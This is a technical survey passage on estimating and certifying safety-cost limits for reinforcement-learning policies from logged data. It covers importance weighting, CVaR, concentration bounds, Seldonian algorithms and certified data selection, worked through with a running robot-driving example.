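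In one group of five tasks with sparse costs, a simulated robot had to reach a goal, press buttons or push an object while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 10 per episode. Li and colleagues trained each method ten times and compared the critics' predictions with the costs in evaluation runs. Early in training, the critics underestimated the costs, and the policies exceeded the limit both while collecting data and in tests.

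They call this underestimation "the major bottleneck" in tasks with sparse costs. As support, they found that removing COX-Q's special exploration strategy made little difference on these tasks. The strategy clearly affected the cost of collecting data on walking and running tasks, where the robot incurs a cost at every step above a speed limit. The biased critics and the violations occurred together, but the experiment doesn't prove that the critics caused the violations.

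COX-Q's bias shrank towards zero during training, while the competing off-policy methods stayed too cautious or unstable. An online learner can correct such a bias because, if it underestimates a hazard, it encounters the hazard and records the resulting safety cost.

That correction can take many failures. In a single training run in a driving simulation, COX-Q learned to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights. The car had 1,123 collisions and off-road incidents while collecting data, not counting the first 5,120 steps. In 2,000 test runs, the finished policy collided 12 times and left the road twice. Such training is usually done in simulation because it can cause so many failures.

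A learner with only a fixed log can't correct itself this way. None of the COX-Q experiments used a fixed log, so they don't show how large the resulting bias would be.

One remedy is to make the critic pessimistic about costs. COX-Q's critics predict a range of possible costs, and the method can discard the lowest predictions. Li and colleagues switched this off for the tasks with sparse costs, because discarding too many predictions can suppress learning, and instead trained the policy on a cautious upper estimate of the cost. They also describe a 2025 method that adds an artificial cost around stored unsafe states, but a log without failures contains no such states.

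### Estimating the worst outcomes

So far, the aim has been to estimate an average cost, but someone worried about disasters may want to know how bad the worst episodes are. A common measure of this is conditional value at risk (CVaR). At level α, CVaR is the average cost of the worst fraction 1 − α of episodes, so CVaR at 95% is the average over the worst 5%. The electric car described earlier uses 39 kWh on average, which is within its battery's capacity of 40 kWh. But the worst half of its trips use 48 kWh, so its CVaR at 50% is 8 kWh above that capacity.

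Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, estimate such measures by first estimating the whole distribution of an episode's total cost. The importance-weighted estimate of the probability that the total cost C exceeds t is

Ŝ(t) = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · 1(Cᵢ > t).

One can calculate the mean, CVaR and many other risk measures from this curve. Another way to estimate the curve is to estimate the probability that the cost is at most t and subtract it from 1, but this is much less precise for rare failures. For the fast candidate, the formula above uses the two expected crashes and has a standard error of 0.014. The alternative uses the 98 or so safe fast journeys, each with a weight of 100, and has a standard error of about 0.1, seven times as large. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a test where an agent had to walk along a slippery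 cliff.

When the only cost is a single crash that ends the journey, CVaR adds no information beyond the crash probability. The fast candidate crashes on 2% of journeys, so the average cost of its worst 5% is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. The standard error is about 0.28, 20 times that of the crash probability estimate. If the log has no fast crash, both estimates are 0. CVaR is more useful when costs vary in size, as energy use does.

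The 2021 and 2022 papers also bound the error. If the estimated curve is off by at most ε at every cost level, then

error in the mean ≤ C̄ · ε

error in CVaR ≤ C̄ · ε/(1 − α),

where C̄ is the largest possible total cost. (The 2021 paper prints the factor for CVaR as 1/α, which doesn't match its own definition of the measure.) For problems with one decision per episode, Huang and colleagues prove in the 2021 paper that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

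ε ≤ 4·w_max·ln(4/δ)/n + 2·√(2·E[w²]·ln(4/δ)/n),

where w_max is the largest weight. For the fast candidate, both w_max and E[w²] are 100, so with 95% confidence the bound on ε is 0.77. The bound on the error in CVaR at 95% is then about 15, although CVaR itself cannot exceed 1.

The 2022 paper also has a lower bound, which concerns every possible estimator. It states that, once the log is long enough, each estimator has an average error of at least a constant times

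C̄/(1 − α) · √(E[w²]/n)

on some problem. Both bounds grow in proportion to 1/(1 − α). Going from the worst 5% of episodes to the worst 0.5% makes them ten times as large, and it takes 100 times as much data to make up for this.

The lower bound cannot hold for every n and α, however. The theorem uses the same constant for every α, so for a given n and a small enough tail, the stated minimum error would be larger than C̄, and no estimate between 0 and C̄ can be that far off. If the candidate itself collects the driving data, all the weights are 1, the tail contains about n(1 − α) episodes, and the error grows only in proportion to 1/√(1 − α). The faster growth can occur when E[w²] stays the same but the large weights fall on increasingly rare outcomes. This is a realistic concern for safety, because the candidate's worst episodes may be the kind that the logging policy avoided.

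In tests on the cliff walk and a simulator of diabetes treatment, both with 200-step episodes, doubly robust methods estimated the cost distribution more accurately than importance sampling. With very little data, a learned model alone was sometimes more accurate still. But that model was accurate mainly for low costs and estimated the high-cost end poorly.

Wu and colleagues avoid weights by extending fitted Q evaluation from averages to whole distributions. For each record, their method draws a next action from the candidate policy and a possible future cost from the distribution learned in the previous round. It adds the recorded cost to the discounted future cost, then fits a new distribution to these sums by maximum likelihood. The method's guarantee requires the logged data to have good coverage.

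For episodes of fixed length, that guarantee limits the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. This distance can be small even when the estimate misses every crash. For example, a distribution in which the fast candidate never crashes is only 0.02 away from the true one.

### Why simulators can produce more failures

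Importance sampling began as a way to make estimates more precise. Someone who controls how the data are collected can make the important events more common, then use weights to correct for the change. Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017) apply this idea to the choice of logging policy in *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search*.

Suppose a candidate policy drives fast on 1% of journeys, crashes on 2% of those, and never crashes at other speeds. Its crash probability is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. If the candidate drives 10,000 journeys, it has about two crashes, which gives a relative error of 71%. If a test policy drives the same number of journeys but goes fast on half of them, it has about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is still 0.0002 on average, but the relative error falls to 10%. Testing the candidate directly would take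 50 times as many journeys to be as precise.

In an ideal case a single episode would be enough. The best sampling policy produces each trajectory τ with probability

p_π(τ) · C(τ)/V_c(π),

so that weight times cost equals V_c(π) every time. Hanna and colleagues show that such a policy exists when the environment is deterministic and all totals are positive. However, one would need to know the answer, V_c(π), to construct it. Their practical method starts from the candidate, runs it, and gradually makes the actions in episodes with large weighted totals more likely.

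In a small grid world, 100 new episodes collected with the adapted policy gave a mean squared error 85% lower than 100 episodes from a partly trained candidate. The error was 31% lower when the candidate was fully trained and its returns varied less. In another test, a single action led to a large reward, and the benefit was greatest when the candidate rarely took that action.

This doesn't help if the rare event comes from the environment instead of the policy's choices. The always-fast robot is an example, since no choice of speed makes a fast journey crash more than 2% of the time. A simulator can avoid this problem by changing the environment too.

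*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 runs for a simulated four-legged robot, where a failure could be a fall, a hard collision, getting stuck or running out of time. At that rate, observing one failure takes about 2,800 runs on average, and observing 100 takes about 280,000.

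A network trained on earlier runs ranked bumps and hollows in the ground by how likely they were to cause a failure. During an evaluation run, the simulator chose risky ground more often than usual and recorded the probability of each choice, so that the results could be weighted to correct for the change. Every type of ground kept some chance of being chosen, because weighting cannot make up for cases that never occur.

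In about 120,000 runs, ordinary sampling would have produced about 43 failures of the original policy. Sampling riskier ground produced at least 681, counting only runs in which an improved version succeeded. Because the weights vary, the estimate is less precise than one from 681 equally weighted failures. It also applies only to the simulator's mixture of terrain, which may differ from the real world.

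He and colleagues used the same approach for 50 trials of a real robot arm picking up a banana. The uneven weights reduced the effective sample size to 12.4. The original policy's estimated failure rate was 11%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 17%.

Reweighting a fixed log changes how much each crash counts but can't add new crashes, because the logging policy and the environment have already determined which records exist. Copying two crash records 50 times each gives 100 records of the same two events. Li and colleagues suggest training cost critics by replaying informative records more often. This may keep a regression from underfitting the crashes, but the statistical uncertainty is still that of two crashes.

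If the logging policy happened to be riskier than the candidate, the weights on failures are below 1, and the log can give a more precise estimate than a direct test of the same length. The 10,000 half-fast journeys above, for example, could have come from a reckless fleet. In constrained learning the situation is often reversed, because a cautious operator collected the data and the learner is searching for a faster policy.

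### Partial remedies

Defining a cost for less serious but more frequent events can extract more information from the same log, if the log contains the data needed to calculate that cost. Suppose the robot skids on 20% of fast journeys and 1% of slower ones, and every crash begins with a skid. The log then contains about 20 skids on fast journeys, which gives a relative error of about 20% for the skid probability, compared with 71% for the crash probability.

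A crash estimate also requires the probability that a skid turns into a crash. The slower journeys include about 99 skids and seven crashes, so about 7% of skids end in a crash. If that rate also applied to fast journeys, their crash probability would be 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.014. The true value is 0.02, because 10% of skids at high speed end in a crash. The near-miss estimate is more precise but 30% too low, and more data of the same kind would not correct it.

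One can avoid this assumption by treating the skid probability as an upper bound on the crash probability. This only requires that every crash begin with a skid, but the bound for fast driving would be 0.2, ten times the true risk. One could also limit skids directly, but choosing a sensible limit again requires knowing how often skids lead to crashes.

Graded costs such as braking force or distance from an obstacle also give the regression a signal at nearly every step, as braking and lane position did in the 2019 racing experiment. A low estimate is misleading if a policy can reduce the graded cost without reducing the danger, for example by braking gently and too late.

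A model of the environment can combine information that never appears together in the log. An engineer might estimate how often roads are icy from weather records and how tyres grip ice from tests on a closed track, then simulate fast driving on icy roads. The engineer can apply the rare-event methods described above to these simulations, but the resulting estimate is reliable only if the model is accurate in the situations with the fewest records. Running more simulations reduces random error but doesn't correct errors in the model. For example, if a model learned from the log cannot produce a crash, no number of simulated journeys will reveal the crash risk.

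Huang and colleagues warn that the bias of such a model can be large and hard to measure when the data cover the relevant situations poorly. Physical knowledge can help more than a flexible model fitted to the log alone, because the laws of friction also apply at speeds missing from the log. Predictions based on these laws still depend on details such as tyre wear and road condition.

Operators can also pool their data. Fifty logs like the robot's would contain about 100 fast crashes and reduce the relative error to 10%. One log of 10,000 journeys from a fleet that drove fast half the time would contain as many fast crashes, so the choice of partner can matter more than the number of partners. To calculate the weights, the analyst needs to know how often each fleet chose each speed.

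Pooling assumes that the same action in the same recorded state has the same risk in every fleet. Suppose the logs don't record tyre quality, and fast journeys have a crash probability of 0.012 in 49 of the 50 fleets but 0.02 in the other, which has worse tyres. The pooled estimate for fast journeys would be about 0.012, with a standard error of 0.0016. Its 95% interval would run from about 0.009 to 0.015, which excludes the true risk for the fleet with worse tyres. That fleet's own log would contain about two crashes in 100 fast journeys, far too few to reveal the difference.

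## How can a safety limit be certified from logged data?

A best estimate of a policy's cost is too low about half the time, so it can't certify that the policy meets a limit. Certification needs an upper bound U, calculated from the log, that is rarely below the true cost:

P( V_c(π) ≤ U ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The analyst certifies the policy if the bound U is at most the limit κ. The probability is over the logs that the logging policy could have produced, since the policy's true cost is fixed. With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance of getting a log whose bound is below the true cost.

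### Hoeffding's bound

Let Xᵢ be the importance weight of logged episode i times its total cost. Each Xᵢ has mean V_c(π) and lies between 0 and b, the largest possible weight times the largest possible cost. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P( V_c(π) − X̄ ≥ t ) ≤ e^(−snt) · E[ exp( s·Σ(V_c(π) − Xᵢ) ) ].

The episodes are independent, so the expectation is a product of n factors. Hoeffding's lemma limits each factor to exp(s²b²/8). The choice s = 4t/b² makes the right side smallest, at exp(−2nt²/b²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

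U = X̄ + b · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For the robot that always drives fast, b is 100. With 10,000 logged journeys and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 1.22, so U is useless as a bound on a probability, which can't exceed 1. Even if no fast journey crashed, it would take about 600 million logged journeys to bring U down to the limit of 0.005.

### Counting crashes directly

The analyst needs a much shorter log if they look only at the fast journeys and count crashes. If the crash probability were 0.005 or more, the chance of m fast journeys without a crash would be at most 0.995ᵐ, which drops below 5% at m = 598. So 598 fast journeys without a crash are enough to certify the limit. Since 1% of logged journeys are fast, the log must contain about 59,800 journeys.

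The first calculation needs 10,000 times as much data, for two reasons. Weighting lets each outcome range from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the fast journeys alone, without weights, would take about 59,900 of them, or six million logged journeys, which is 100 times less data. The other factor of 100 arises because Hoeffding's inequality allows for outcomes as variable as a coin toss, but a yes-or-no outcome with a probability near 0.005 varies far less.

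A test that allows no crashes rejects many safe policies. A robot with a crash probability of 0.001 per journey, a fifth of the limit, has at least one crash in 598 journeys about 45% of the time. A test of 1,258 journeys can allow two crashes at the same confidence, and this robot would pass it 87% of the time. The analyst has to fix the test's length in advance, because extending it after each crash until the robot passes would raise the chance of passing an unsafe robot.

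The robot's existing log is enough to certify some policies. If four of its 3,900 medium journeys ended in a crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate of "always medium" is about 0.0023, well below the limit. But 100 fast journeys are too few to certify "always fast", since the bound is 0.03 even if none of them ended in a crash.

Long episodes make direct counting impractical. In the 20-step example with two actions per step, getting 598 matching episodes would take about 627 million logged episodes. If the recorded state captures everything that affects the risk, one can bound each step separately. In the two-decision example, 100 of 1,000 fast starts reached ice, and 38 of 190 fast drives on ice ended in a crash. Multiplying a 97.5% upper bound for each probability gives an upper bound of 0.032 on the crash probability, at 95% confidence. The bound is 0.062 when calculated from only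 the 100 journeys that were fast at both decisions, two of which crashed.

### Tighter bounds and approximate ones

An empirical Bernstein bound uses the measured standard deviation σ̂ of the weighted costs:

U = X̄ + σ̂ · √( 2·ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7b·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The term containing the range b now shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. If no logged fast journey ends in a crash, σ̂ is zero, and about 172,000 logged journeys are enough to certify the robot's limit.

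Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh tightened this kind of bound in 2015 for importance-weighted returns, where a few enormous weights can make b too large to be useful. They capped the weighted returns at a threshold chosen using a separate part of the data. Capping cannot raise the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true mean, which is what a guarantee on reward requires.

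Cutting off large costs biases a safety estimate in the wrong direction, because it makes the policy look safer. Subtracting a lower bound on the probability of a safe journey from 1 instead gives an upper bound on the probability of a crash. Like estimates of the cost distribution, this method is less precise when crashes are rare. In 10,000 records with 100 fast journeys and no crashes, the Bernstein bound on the cost is 0.086, but the same bound applied to safe journeys gives 0.36. Cutting off values would not help here, because all the fast journeys have the same weight.

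In a second 2015 paper, the same three researchers also used two approximate methods that need less data. Student's t-test treats the average as normally distributed:

U = X̄ + t_{1−δ, n−1} · σ̂ / √n.

The factor t is about 1.645 for a long log at 95% confidence. The bootstrap resamples the log with replacement to make many new ones, recalculates the estimate for each, and takes a high percentile of the results, with corrections for bias and skew.

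The table compares the 95% upper bounds on the fast robot's crash probability from a log with 10,000 journeys, 100 of them fast.

| Method | Bound with no fast crash | Bound with two fast crashes | Logged journeys needed to certify 0.005 with no fast crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, weighted costs | 1.22 | 1.24 | 600 million |
| Empirical Bernstein, weighted costs | 0.086 | 0.145 | 172,000 |
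| Direct count of fast crashes | 0.030 | 0.062 | 59,800 |
| Student's t, weighted costs | 0 | 0.043 | Any number |

The last row shows why approximate bounds are least reliable for rare costs. If the log contains no crash during fast driving, the estimate and its standard error are zero, so the t-test and the bootstrap certify any limit. If the true crash probability of fast driving were 0.006, a fifth over the limit, 55% of logs would contain no such crash, and the t-test would wrongly certify the policy from each of them, even though its nominal error rate is 5%. Both methods become more accurate once the log contains many relevant failures.

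### Why selection spoils a valid bound

All these bounds apply to a policy chosen without looking at the data. Suppose a learner has 20 policies, each with a crash probability of 0.005, and 598 separate journeys for each. Each policy has a 5% chance of showing no crashes, so there is a 64% chance that at least one policy shows none, and a learner looking for a policy that passes will find it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, describe this as a bias towards "estimates that understate their true risk".

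One remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidate policies so that the bounds hold for all of them at once. With 20 candidates, each policy then needs 1,196 journeys without a crash instead of 598, and with 2,949 candidates it needs about 2,200.

For the robot, bounds on medium and fast driving that hold simultaneously also cover every mixture of the two, so the learner can choose a mixture after computing the bounds. With four medium crashes and two fast ones in the log, the analyst can certify at most about 3.5% fast journeys, while the limit actually allows 21%. The certified mixture earns 2.07 per journey, compared with 2.42 for the best one.

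A neural network can represent an unlimited number of policies, so a simple count of candidates doesn't work. The other main remedy is to test the chosen policy on data not used to choose it.

### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, turned this idea into a general framework, which they named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm a must satisfy

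P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the dataset and g measures unwanted behaviour. For a cost limit, g(π) = V_c(π) − κ. The requirement applies to the algorithm, so its designer has to make sure that the algorithm rarely returns an unsafe policy, whatever the distribution of the data. A common version has four steps:

1. Split the log at random into a selection part and a test part.
2. Use the selection part to choose one candidate policy.
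3. Calculate the upper bound U for that candidate on the test part.
4. Return the candidate if U ≤ κ. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

After "No Solution Found", the operator can keep the existing policy or collect more data. Adjusting the candidate and testing it again on the same test data would bring back the selection problem. Five such tests, each with a 5% error rate, could raise the total error rate to as much as 25%.

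When choosing a candidate policy, the learner should consider whether it is likely to pass the safety test. Suppose the robot's log is split in half, with one half used for selection and the other for testing. The selection half contains no fast crash 37% of the time, and a learner that relied on the estimated cost would then choose "always fast". The test half has only about 50 fast journeys, too few to certify a limit of 0.005, so the algorithm would return nothing. A learner that predicts this would choose "always medium" instead. The test half has about 1,950 medium journeys, and the policy passes if at most four of them ended in a crash, which happens 95% of the time.

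Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm on simulated insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. The policy set the dose before each meal, and the constraint was that dangerously low blood sugar must not become more common than under the initial policy. An ordinary algorithm often made it more common, even though its reward function penalised such episodes. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. Zero failures in 200 trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

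The guarantee is that the algorithm returns an unsafe policy at most 5% of the time, but more than 5% of the policies it returns can be unsafe. If every candidate is unsafe, the algorithm meets the requirement by returning "No Solution Found" at least 95% of the time, even though any policy it does return is unsafe.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

Splitting the log leaves less data for both selection and testing. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole log for both. It adds random noise to the selection, so that the choice depends only weakly on any single record.

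This method is for problems with one decision per person, a few possible treatments, known logging probabilities and a finite list of policies. It calculates the margin by which each policy's confidence bound satisfies the limits. It adds noise to this margin and to a threshold, and keeps the policies whose noisy margin exceeds the noisy threshold, up to a maximum number. It then recalculates their bounds on the same data, without noise but at a stricter confidence level. Of the policies that pass, it returns the one with the best estimated outcome. If none passes, it returns the existing policy.

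The selection is ε-stable if changing one record multiplies the probability of any selection by at most e^ε. The stricter error level is

δ′ = (δ − ζ) · exp( −nε²/2 − ε·√( n·ln(2/ζ)/2 ) ),

where ζ is any small number below δ. With ε = 0.1/√n, as in the experiments, and the best ζ, a target of 10% becomes about 8.1%. The correction therefore costs little.

Cho and colleagues applied SNPL to a randomised trial of text messages. The company wanted to retain more users without raising messaging costs by more than 50%. They considered 2,949 candidate policies and drew logs of different sizes from about 13,000 records. With 12,000 records and bounds valid at any sample size, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs. The best of the other methods, which included data splitting and a Bonferroni correction, did so in 34%. SNPL had no unsafe results. Data splitting with approximate normal bounds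 had an error rate of up to 44% on logs of 500 records or fewer, against a target of 10%.

However, the noise may be too large for the selection to be useful. According to the paper's formulas, the noise scale at 12,000 records is about 29, while the true margins lie between −1 and 1, so the first stage would keep about ten policies almost at random. Drawing ten policies in advance and testing only those could give much the same result with no stability correction. Random selection works if most candidates are acceptable, which may have been true of the text-message policies, since the researchers had built them from separate data. On synthetic data with a stronger signal and 2,500 policies, SNPL returned a new policy in only 20% of runs, compared with 54% for the Bonferroni correction.

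### Staying close to the logging policy

Another approach restricts the learner to changes that the log can support. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extend a method called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping to several rewards and costs. The original method changes the logging policy only for state-action pairs with more than a chosen number of records. The version they build on allows small changes elsewhere, provided that in every state

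Σ e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε,

where the sum is over actions, and e(s, a) is an error bound that shrinks as the number of records grows.

Suppose the error bounds for the three-speed robot are 0.04 for slow, 0.05 for medium and 0.3 for fast driving, and the allowance ε is 0.01. Moving one percentage point of probability from medium to fast uses 0.0035 of the allowance, so the share of fast journeys can rise from 1% to at most 3.9%. Moving one point from slow to medium uses only 0.0009, so up to 11 points can move.

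A second condition requires the new policy's average action in every state to be at least as good as the logging policy's on each reward and cost separately, according to a model estimated from the log. The learner finds the best policy under both conditions by solving a linear program for each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, this policy is worse than the logging policy on any objective by at most ε·v_max/(1 − γ), where v_max is the largest possible total.

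This guarantee limits how much the learned policy's own cost can exceed the logging policy's. Satija and colleagues explain how to extend it to a fixed limit, in which case the method returns no solution if the limit is too strict. They don't assume, as the 2019 guarantee does, that the data cover every possible policy, an assumption they criticise as hard to check and often false. However, the learned policy can't move far from the logging policy. At γ = 0.99 and v_max = 1, keeping the possible increase in cost below 0.001 requires ε = 0.00001, which would leave the robot's policy almost unchanged.

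The method also needs finite sets of states and actions, because its error bounds depend on how many times each exact action appears in the log.

### Certifying a learned safety score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian procedure to language models. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and an episode has one step. People compare pairs of responses, and these comparisons train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness.

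Training maximises the reward while keeping the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation below the limit, which is deliberately stricter than limiting the average alone. The trained model then responds to held-out prompts, the cost model scores the responses, and a t-test gives the upper bound on the average cost. The method needs no importance weights because the cost model can score responses that are not in the logged data.

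The guarantee therefore covers the policy's average score, but that score comes from a learned cost model, so the test misses any kind of harm that the model fails to detect. The guarantee also assumes that the average is normally distributed and that users will send the same kinds of prompts after deployment.

The limit is also hard to interpret because the cost model is trained only on differences between the scores of two responses. Adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well but could make a passing model fail. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, included extra terms that raised the scores of harmful responses and lowered those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out. The printed algorithm also compares the bound with zero instead of the chosen limit τ, which is correct only when τ = 0.

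In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 1,000 training prompts and a permitted error rate of 10%, the method never returned an unsafe model. At 95% confidence, this is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials do not show whether the test would catch an unsafe one. A separate experiment with a larger model included one trial at each of five limits. The method met all five, and Safe RLHF failed the two strictest.

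### Certifying the average over many logs

Conformal Policy Control, by Prinster and colleagues, starts from a policy π₀ that is known to be safe and a new policy π₁ trained for high reward. It deploys a compromise between them:

π_β(a | s) ∝ min( π₁(a | s), β · π₀(a | s) ).

As β increases, the policy shifts from nearly the safe policy to nearly the new one. The method raises β step by step and stops before the weighted average loss in the safe policy's data exceeds the limit. As a precaution, it calculates this average as if the data included one more episode with the largest possible weight and loss.

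Suppose π₀ is the robot's logging policy and π₁ drives fast 90% of the time, medium 5% and slow 5%. The table shows the approximate result for a limit of 0.005 and a log of 10,000 journeys, 100 of them fast, if crashes at the lower speeds are as frequent as expected.

| Fast crashes in the log | Probability of such a log | Share of fast journeys allowed | True crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
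| 0 | 13.5% | 46% | 0.0096 |
| 1 | 27.1% | 22% | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 27.1% | 15% | 0.0035 |
| 3 | 18.0% | 11% | 0.0028 |

Averaged over all possible logs, the crash probability is about 0.0044, which meets the limit. But in 13.5% of cases, the operator would deploy a policy with almost twice the permitted risk. The method's guarantee allows this because it limits only the expected loss over logs. It does not ensure that a given log leads to a safe policy with probability 1 − δ.

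The guarantee applies to the policy that the operator deploys, including the effect of choosing β from the data. Its exact form allows the policy to exceed the limit by an amount that depends on how much β would change if one record were replaced. It also requires known action probabilities, and both policies must give some probability to the same actions, which rules out a deterministic policy with continuous controls unless one adds a little randomness. The exact weights take too much computation over many rounds, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

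The tests used much higher risk limits than the robot's. In one test, a learner chose which data points to label, and the method kept infeasible choices within a 20% limit on three datasets. In another, a small language model proposed sequences in a simplified version of protein design. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals rose above 80%. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better final sequences than no limit, probably because they wasted fewer trials.

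### Certifying the training data

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) certifies the data that a policy learns from. The method applies when nobody can write down a cost for every step, but people can judge which of two short clips looks safer. A model trained on these comparisons gives each logged episode a safety score. The method keeps the episodes that score above a threshold and trains a policy to imitate them.

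To choose the threshold, someone labels 200 randomly drawn episodes as within or over the cost budget. The method starts with the top 15% of episodes by score and tests whether more than 25% of them could be unsafe. About 30 of the labelled episodes fall in this group, and the group passes at 90% confidence if at most four of those labelled episodes are unsafe. The method then lowers the threshold in steps until a test fails, and keeps the last threshold that passed. If the first test fails, it issues no certificate and falls back on a cautious selection.

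The certificate limits the share of unsafe episodes in the training set, but Haroon and Fleming state that it doesn't limit the policy's cost. On 15 tasks from the DSRL benchmark, the method certified four training sets, while 12 of the policies had an average cost within the budget when run in the simulator. On a simulated swimming robot, 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, below the 25% limit, but the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. The method didn't certify this training set, even though it met the limit. Imitating only safe episodes also failed on three of 20 tasks, so even a training set with no unsafe episodes doesn't guarantee a safe policy.

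The experiments also show that a certificate can be misleading when certificates are rare. In each setting, at most 7.8% of the 2,000 new label draws produced a false certificate, below the permitted 10%. But on one walking robot, fewer than 1% of draws produced a certificate, and all of those certificates were false. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting the estimated certification rate along with the certificate.

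A certified training set can also help other learners. The Constrained Decision Transformer exceeded the budget on two navigation tasks when it was trained on the full log. When it was retrained on certified selections from four tasks, including those two, it stayed within the budget in all 36 runs. All these tests used labels from the benchmark's cost function, so they don't show how well the method works with human judgements.

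Haroon and Fleming also bounded the finished policies' costs by running them in the simulator. An empirical Bernstein bound certified that ten of the 15 policies had expected costs within the budget on every training seed, while 12 had average costs within the budget. Across all tasks, the upper bound on the probability that an episode exceeds its budget was 22.4%. These bounds apply to the policies' own behaviour, but calculating them requires running the policies.
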